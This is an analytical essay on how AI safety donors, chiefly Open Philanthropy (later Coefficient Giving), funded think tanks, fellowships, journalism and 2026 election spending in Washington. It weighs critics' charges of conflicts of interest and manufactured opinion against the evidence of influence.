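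One of his examples is Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot who read a shortened version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* and asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to persuade teachers and writers instead, because politicians would follow them. Fisher made money by bringing factory farming of chickens to Britain and used some of it to found the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank. The institute produced more than 300 publications over three decades, and another organisation Fisher founded helped create 36 institutes in 18 countries.

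Vaughan drew three main lessons. Effective altruists tended to count money, recruits and attention, and should put more value on serious scholarship. They had focused on finding people their own organisations might hire, and should develop intellectual talent more widely. They might also be bolder in describing the world they wanted, as Hayek had urged liberals to be. Vaughan was nervous about this last lesson because some free-marketeers had come to treat markets as good whether or not they worked, so no evidence could change their minds.

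He also warns about the roles of luck and money. Margaret Thatcher might have lost power without the Falklands War, or if Labour had chosen a more moderate leader. Business supplied much of the movement's money, and governments that claimed to believe in free markets then rescued banks that had made bad loans. Support for Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile did the movement lasting damage.

Vaughan took most of the tactics from the movement's writings, including a book published by Fisher's institute. He warned that successful movements rewrite their history, but readers can't easily correct for that if they have only the movement's version. Much of his advice is still sensible. He wrote about effective altruism in general and did not mention AI.

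Muehlhauser, who was working for Open Philanthropy, was directly concerned with AI. He wanted to know how funders had helped young fields to grow, and he began with the organisation's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, published collections of cases and suggestions from colleagues. He then chose cases based on how much the field seemed to resemble research on the risks of advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and whether good sources were available. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories and wrote down his impressions.

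Muehlhauser studied bioethics most thoroughly. In the 1960s heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors' organisations were reluctant to deal with. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and foundations paid for the first bioethics centres. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent of schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimated that funders had spent $10 million to $20 million up to the end of the 1970s, very little for changing how a profession handles such questions, and he thought they had been lucky.

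Muehlhauser's examples of slow growth were cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Early supporters of both sought public support before they had done much technical work, and were rude about scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He was unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may not have been feasible.

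He found that funders had tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, including workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. But choosing cases with good sources probably makes these methods look better than they are, because people seldom write the history of a field that never got going.

He gave the conservative legal movement much less time than bioethics. He wanted to spend under ten hours on its history, and he relied mainly on Teles, whose book he thought might be the most impressive he had read. He checked a few other sources, which generally agreed with it. This was reasonable for a first impression, but it was too little time to test Teles's account against the archives, so Open Philanthropy was learning about the movement largely through one scholar.

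Muehlhauser thought that backing from large companies and rich people, who stood to gain, may have been the biggest single reason for the free-market movement's success. His most important warning was that, if so, the same methods may work less well for ideas that do not enrich anyone powerful. He did not apply this to AI by name, but it could clearly apply to a field that asks companies to slow down or spend more on precautions.

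His own cases suggest that the problem is serious but not hopeless. American environmentalists often obstructed business and sometimes sought benefits only for animals or wilderness, yet they won major laws. But they had many small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Foundations helped start many of the groups, but a few rich people could not have supplied that many voters. The bioethicists managed without a mass membership because officials needed experts and few others had prepared. Relying on wealthy backers also has drawbacks, as the first conservative law firms found.

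Neither study names a grant that anyone made because of it. Muehlhauser comes closest, writing that AI risk was the area where Open Philanthropy was most likely to apply his lessons soon. That is good evidence of the organisation's intentions but weaker evidence of its actions. Open Philanthropy later funded AI fellowships and policy centres, which fit his findings. But he had called such methods obvious, and a funder who had read no history would probably have tried them too. A harsh outside report on its AI grantees, followed by deep cuts, would be a much clearer sign that it had learned from the conservatives.

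## AI safety donors in Washington, 2017 to 2026

In his study of earlier movements, Muehlhauser found that research centres and fellowships often helped a young field grow. He later investigated or recommended about $120 million in Open Philanthropy grants to two think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND. It is still unclear how far the history guided him.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to the AI laboratory OpenAI, then a nonprofit. A spokesman told Politico for its 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the money was for safety work, not an investment.

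### Grants to think tanks

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It gave its reasons in a note on the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to make large decisions about AI, with effects that would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so good advice might matter a great deal. It also thought national security officials cared too much about having better technology than their rivals, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage an arms race. CSET would write reports, brief officials, and prepare its staff and students for policy jobs.

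Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give officials useful advice, and that drawing their attention to AI might lead them to regulate it too soon. The plan depended heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money in August 2021, even though Matheny had by then left for the White House. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, which brought its funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy lists that month's grant at $38.9 million.

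Open Philanthropy also funded Matheny's work in his next job, as president of RAND, a much older think tank that does most of its research for the government. Teles had advised donors to accept vague goals when they trusted the people doing the work, and Open Philanthropy trusted Matheny enough to let him decide how to spend each gift. Politico reported the 2023 gift for biosecurity as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists it at $14 million.

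| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | Addition to the first grant | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support for three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon fellowship | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows | Politico |
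| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China centre and research | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and research | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |

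Both think tanks say the money does not affect their conclusions. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and RAND said strict rules kept funders from influencing its analysis. Long, general grants make their claims easier to believe, because researchers don't have to please the funder every few months. But nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, so its staff would have known what the funder cared about without being told.

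### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service finds people who know about AI or biotechnology, teaches them how Washington works, and pays them while they work in government or at a think tank. Its founders started the fellowship while consulting for Open Philanthropy and then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit.

Applicants to Horizon's fellowship don't need policy experience. Those applying to start in 2027 answered written questions, then went through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026.

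The successful applicants train part-time and online for ten weeks so they can keep their jobs or finish their degrees, according to a notice for Rutgers students. The 2026 fellows studied how the federal government works, how to write a policy memo, and the main debates about AI and biosecurity. Opportunity Desk, which lists fellowships, says their training ended with a weekend in Washington.

Fellows then look for a host in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. They decide where to apply, but Horizon introduces them to possible hosts, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place.

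Once a fellow starts, the host directs the work and Horizon pays the salary. Grantable, which collects information on grants, lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. A senator's office therefore gets a staffer who understands AI without spending its own budget. ALEC's model bills appealed to state legislators for a similar reason.

Politico reports that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, have used similar arrangements for years.

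It has become harder to tell who funds Horizon. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to Granted AI, which compiles foundations' tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million received through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, so their filings don't show whose accounts the money came from. National Philanthropic Trust's filing gives the purpose of its grant as "health".

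### The conflict-of-interest objection

In autumn 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was working on AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Politico found that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

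Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues that their funder has an interest in or draft laws that could benefit that funder. He considered Horizon a clear case because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board.

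David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee using a seemingly separate foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from the group. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start. He called the idea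 that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided".

The evidence of a financial motive is weak. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and people disagreed about whether the companies would gain from the rules safety advocates wanted. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only the largest companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would protect them from competitors. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would add costs for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for smaller developers. Many experts rejected Levine's claim, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

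The fellows' beliefs are a better reason for concern, because a fellow who fears a catastrophe will raise it with a senator without instruction from a donor. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy document stated that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's page no longer has this language. Horizon may well have stopped asking about such beliefs, but it would attract many people who hold them anyway. People worried about AI are more likely than most to move to Washington to work on it, and an effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

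Spokespeople for several offices replied that elected officials made the decisions. Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides. Young's fellow had little to do with AI, and a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. But Open Philanthropy had told applicants on its website that fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress, which is what Stretton wanted to forbid.

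A strict version of Stretton's rule would also exclude many scientists, since the scientific societies that sponsor congressional fellows have an interest in research budgets. Congress would then depend more on lobbyists for technical advice. Zwetsloot said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Skaggs's demand is easier to meet. Horizon already publishes its fellows' names and biographies, and it could also name its large donors.

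Other critics, including Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to the priorities. They feared that Congress would focus its limited attention on speculative disasters and ignore bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might pass only one law on AI before it moved on. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts could study both sets of problems, which may be true but does not address the concern about Congress.

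Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. People who apply for such a fellowship usually want that career already, so the programme can't be credited with keeping all of them there.

### New groups and new donors

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and several more advocacy groups opened in Washington the following year. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) linked most of them to effective altruism. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which publishes polls, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and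 finance. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, said he alone was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risks by then at more than $330 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation relied on Gastfriend alone at first but soon gained other funding. Kindora, another site that compiles tax filings, lists it among the recipients of 2025 grants from Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of the main funder.

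Donors also funded journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Open Philanthropy has supported, pays for reporters to spend about a year in established newsrooms and publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Like Horizon, it provides expertise that its hosts can't easily afford, and it faces similar suspicion about donor influence. Editors decide what a fellow writes, just as a senator decides what to propose, but the donor still affects which subjects get a full-time reporter.

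In October 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving the next month, appealed to other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It already advised more than 20 individuals who gave large amounts to AI safety, and it offered to build a set of recommended grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. It admitted that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the field's money, and that this had drawbacks. For example, it had been slow to put more money into technical safety research, and was glad that an independent fund had made some of those grants first.

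Its main argument was that the source of money matters more in politics than in most charity. A million dollars buys the same number of malaria nets whoever gives it. But a conservative think tank gains credibility from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy needs European donors. Good Ventures was also unwilling to fund some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI.

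Many grantees wanted less than half of their income to come from any one donor, so a new donor's gift could raise a grantee's budget by more than the gift itself. Suppose a think tank accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has $1 million from other donors. It can take only $1 million from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures would give more. If a new donor gives $200,000, the think tank can take another $200,000 from Good Ventures, and its budget grows by $400,000.

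Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it recommended to outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It was looking for donors, so it had an incentive to be optimistic, and nobody can measure a policy institute's cost-effectiveness very precisely.

Employees of AI companies are the most likely source of much larger donations. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and a stock market listing makes it much easier for founders and employees to sell shares and donate the proceeds. Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That would put AI safety funding at roughly $450 million to $750 million that year. If people from Anthropic set aside $20 billion for charity, gave away 5 per cent of it each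 year and put half of those donations into AI safety, they would add $500 million a year, about as much as the whole field received in 2024.

This money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on fortunes made in AI. Donors who still hold Anthropic shares have a financial interest in how the government regulates Anthropic and its competitors. A listing also helps with this because donors can sell their shares before they fund advocacy, and grantees could reasonably ask whether they have done so.

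### The move into elections

The AI industry was already raising large sums for elections when many of the safety donors joined in. In August 2025, technology investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours rapid AI development and a single federal law overriding state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

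Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving because of Leading the Future's early fundraising (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). He did not want a repeat of 2024, when, he thought, crypto money had too much influence on candidates' views of regulation. Other donors also said they were motivated less by party or specific policies than by fear that industry money would silence candidates.

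Curi reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4).

The largest group on this side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) whose leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation. One of its super PACs supports Democrats, another supports Republicans and a third supports both. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group doesn't have to name its donors, and Anthropic disclosed its own gift, according to The Texas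 Tribune (2026). Voters therefore could not identify who gave most of the other $60 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy, reports that Anthropic's total had reached $40 million by November.

In 2023, critics could link Horizon to Anthropic only through a donor's investment and a marriage. Three years later, Anthropic was directly funding a group that campaigns in elections. The tech critic Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also benefit from them, and its gifts alone can't show which matters more. But a company can't use Levine's defence of Open Philanthropy, which was that nobody involved had a financial motive.

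The industry's side was also divided. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Meta funded its own super PACs in Texas and California.

Both sides spent heavily on a few races. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, AI and tech groups spent more than $29 million for and against Alex Bores (NPR, via WYSU, 2026). Bores, a state legislator, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents.

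### What happened in November 2026

Gage's guide counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6. Industry groups spent $27.9 million, much less than their announced fundraising had suggested, and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and by Tomorrow Together, which is led by Democratic campaigners. Both groups worry more about who controls AI than about catastrophes.

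| Group | Position | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against strict regulation | Lost three competitive races, won in safe seats and in one Florida district |
| Public First's super PACs | For regulation | Four Democrats won. Four Republicans lost and one won |
| Tomorrow Together | For regulation | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | For regulation | All five candidates it opposed lost |

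Leading the Future's biggest general-election bet was the Senate race in South Carolina, where the candidate it backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future said it had a plan for several elections and that 2028 would be the real test.

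Election records like these can mislead. The crypto industry's super PAC network claimed a success rate of 92 per cent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Most of the candidates that pro-regulation groups opposed were Republicans, who might have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

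Public First supported candidates from both parties, which helps separate the effect of its money from that of the Democratic wave. If its support had been decisive, its Republicans should have done well too, but only one of the five whom Gage names won. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First. Nine candidates are too few to measure an effect, but the pattern looks much more like the result of a good year for Democrats than of AI safety money.

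Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer the day after the election, similarly thought that AI had not decided voters' choices, except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters rejected data centres in dozens of those measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as the cost of living. Voters who named AI may have been thinking about electricity bills, which are not what most AI safety donors worry about.

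Hashim nevertheless expected the result to change AI policy. He argued that members of Congress would fear industry money less after seeing it fail, and that large Democratic majorities would have less need to compromise. He predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a law requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models. The bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and Hashim conceded that nothing about Trump was certain.

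His point about fear is persuasive, because a super PAC can influence legislators who merely believe it could defeat them. Eliosoff and other donors gave money to weaken that belief, and they may have succeeded even if their spending did not change the result of any race. The forecast of a strong law is more speculative, and Transformer's publisher has received money from the largest AI safety funder.

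### What they can show for the money

Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal lists achievements from ten years of AI grants, none of which is a law. The best-supported achievements are technical. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a Stanford test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and supported LAB-Bench, which tests knowledge useful in biology. Developers and government institutes use both to check models before release. The institutes had to choose a test and chose these, which is fairly good evidence of influence, though other tests might have served nearly as well.

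The list also includes Redwood Research's work on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to evade control, which the UK AI Security Institute has taken up. Some other items mostly measure activity. BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses, has trained more than 4,500 people. MATS, a research training programme, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but many of them probably wanted to before they applied.

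In 2021, CSET offered similar evidence of its influence. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a national commission on AI had cited its research, and former staff worked at the National Security Council and in Congress. Officials had read CSET's work and hired its people, but this evidence doesn't show that they decided anything differently as a result.

The licensing proposal shows how hard it is to prove influence. In April 2023, the month of RAND's first gift from Open Philanthropy, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND's spokesman, it was not yet final.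 Later that year, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system. But Altman had also been urging Congress to adopt licences, so the senators could have got the idea from OpenAI. Congress did not pass their plan.

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write part of President Biden's executive order of that October, the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. This is more direct evidence of influence than a citation or a former employee's job title, but such gains can be easily lost, as this one was when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

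California bills list their official sponsors, which makes some influence there easy to see. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose advocacy arm co-sponsored a bill by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks. The governor vetoed it, then signed a narrower bill by Wiener the following year. In November 2026 Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

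## Who compares AI safety funding with earlier influence networks, 2023 to 2026

Critics of AI safety donors seldom compare them with the Koch network, the Federalist Society or the Mont Pelerin Society. Effective altruists looking for a model to follow have taken more interest in these precedents than journalists or scholars have. Critics tend to compare the donors with something their own audience already distrusts. For example, a former adviser to the Biden White House cited a technology billionaire, while conservative groups cite censorship.

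### Experts in the right offices

The former adviser, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, was one of the critics who feared that Congress would neglect AI's present harms. In October 2023 he compared Open Philanthropy's growing network with the one that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had recently built in Washington. He told Politico it was "the same playbook" of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* added that both networks worked through the think tanks that officials rely on for technical advice.

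Venkatasubramanian worried most that Congress might adopt the network's priorities without noticing the hidden conflicts of interest behind them. He also called it smart to reach students early, because views formed at that age tend to last. That remark could also apply to the Federalist Society, though Politico does not quote him on it.

David Skaggs wanted people to ask whether they would object if the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paid for congressional staff through a separate foundation. The comparison was hypothetical, and he did not claim that the committee had ever done so. It is a good test of a disclosure rule because it makes people apply the rule to a cause they may dislike, but it is not evidence that AI safety donors have comparable influence.

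Most of the replies to Politico were about money and independence. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to charity, to make advanced AI safer. RAND said it had reviewed its president's seat on a trust set up by Anthropic, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". The Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said many of its grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophes.

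The last of these replies comes closest to answering Venkatasubramanian, who complained about where people worked as well as who profited. Critics and supporters agreed that one reason the network grew was that Washington had very few staff who understood the technology. Schmidt and Open Philanthropy could each fill that gap without copying the other.

Conservatives later made a similar charge. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes the accusation in its title, but it also quotes a source close to the Horizon fellowship who had met many of the fellows and found that they disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. That source may have wanted to protect the programme. Some fellows had also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation, and these are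 better evidence because anyone can check them.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By 2025 critics were accusing the donors of manufacturing public opinion. That November David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on what he said was a $1 billion campaign by the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The name recalls the "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 term for the armed forces and arms makers, who both gained from military spending. Sacks's term implies that people who warn about AI have a similar interest in keeping the public afraid.

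According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 per cent in the United States. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

The poll can't show that, because China and the United States also differ in their governments, press and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. Better evidence would be a fall in American support after the donors began paying for publicity, especially among people who had seen it.

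Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also carried unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Sacks more directly. He said that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talked about. If the donors had paid for a campaign about extinction, it had apparently not persuaded most people to worry about it.

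Adelstein's argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. By September 2026 a Politico poll had found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. People may tell a pollster this and still care more about their jobs. But the donors' main concern is no longer unusual, and the poll doesn't show whether their money, the AI companies' own warnings or people's experience of AI did most to spread it.

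Adelstein also objected to the whole line of argument, saying that the fact that some wealthy people think AI is dangerous is no reason to think it safe. He is right, but Sacks also made a claim about why the public holds its views, and that claim could be true even if AI is very dangerous.

### Counting the money

Sacks took his account of the donors from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology. She has spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Her map includes hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. In 2025 she traced much of the money to a small circle of effective altruist donors. Besides Moskovitz, she named Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed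 in 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. She concluded that the movement was "top down" and not grassroots.

Estimates of the sums involved have grown quickly, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants, to 2023 | $330 million | One funder's grants on AI risk |
| Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | More than $1 billion | Several donors' support for work on existential risk from AI |
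| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Past grants plus projected ones |
| Bull Moose Project, spent | $5.9 billion | Money from a network of donors around Coefficient Giving |
| Bull Moose Project, pledged | $37.8 billion | Further public pledges by the same network |

Weiss-Blatt published the 2026 figure in her own post. About 71 per cent of it, or roughly $2 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving, and about $835 million comes from all other donors combined. This is good support for her claim that the money is concentrated, and Coefficient Giving has acknowledged how much of the field's funding it supplies.

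The total is less useful as a measure of influence because it includes projected grants, which can't have affected what anyone thinks today. A list of grants also can't show that the recipients work together. Roytburg notes that the groups on the map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Evidence of coordination would be something like the Koch network's pooled funds and central staff, which a funding map isn't designed to detect.

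The New York Post publicised the Bull Moose Project's much larger figures. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the story and calls it deceptive. The figures give some reason for suspicion, because the story mentions only about $611 million of the $5.9 billion, roughly a tenth, as going to candidates, undisclosed political groups and AI safety organisations. The rest presumably went to other causes, such as malaria vaccines, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

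Coefficient Giving thinks AI safety still receives too little money. That is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's figures, since a field can depend heavily on one donor and still be underfunded.

### The "censorship industry"

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026) made a conservative comparison that was more specific about how the network might work. It compared AI safety with the early "censorship industry", its name for the researchers, nonprofits and officials who had tried to limit disinformation on social media. It argued that in both cases, supposedly neutral experts with partisan views used safety to justify becoming overseers of a new technology.

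The Foundation for Freedom Online described a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publish alarming results, and philanthropists pay for journalists to cover them. In its account, the public then demands more oversight, which gives the evaluators more power. It was especially worried by proposals to place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, because it thought the evaluators could influence what AI systems tell people.

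This description is partly accurate, since donors do fund journalists who cover AI and organisations that investigate failures. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant supporting Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But fire inspectors also get more work when the public fears fires, and this does not make their reports false. To show that the evaluators exaggerate, critics would have to compare the evaluators' findings with those of people who have nothing to gain.

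The Foundation for Freedom Online relies instead on the evaluators' careers and opinions. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 advised Facebook's Oversight Board on what to do about Donald Trump's account. He suggested options between restoring the account and banning it, such as delaying posts for seven days or making readers answer questions before seeing content that broke the rules. In 2023 he joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in involving the public in setting AI rules.

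Ovadya's career connects the two fields. The Foundation for Freedom Online calls his 2021 proposals censorship. Some of them would have made Trump's posts harder to read, but they would have been milder than the suspension Facebook had already imposed. OpenAI's programme was about consulting the public, which is quite different from testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The case against METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is weaker. The Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, but that opinion has no obvious bearing on whether METR's tests are sound. The foundation also objects that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. That funding makes RAND less dependent on private donors, so the objection supports an argument about government power better than one about billionaires.

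*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, also links AI safety to censorship. It accuses effective altruists of using a group called Humans First to fake a grassroots movement on the right. It argues that conservatives who join will end up supporting rules written and enforced by institutions that include no conservatives. The complaint about who would write the rules deserves an answer even if the movement is genuine, and Coefficient Giving has partly conceded it by saying the field needs recognisably conservative donors.

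Critics also see the donors' influence at publications funded to cover other subjects. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that The Argument, a centre-left publication, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for articles on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Argument later ran several pieces critical of AI companies. Since the grant was for other subjects, the criticism depends on editors trying to please a donor without being asked. That is possible, but many publications without such grants also ran critical articles about AI.

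### The administration against effective altruism

By the autumn of 2026, officials were attacking effective altruism by name. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". It echoes Trump's promise of "Americanism, not globalism" at the 2016 Republican convention, which suggests that officials wanted supporters to see the movement as another foreign-minded elite. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

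The movement is easy to portray this way. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of its members in which 70 per cent leaned left, 75 per cent were white, nearly 69 per cent were men and the average age was 32. Some members have supported open borders.

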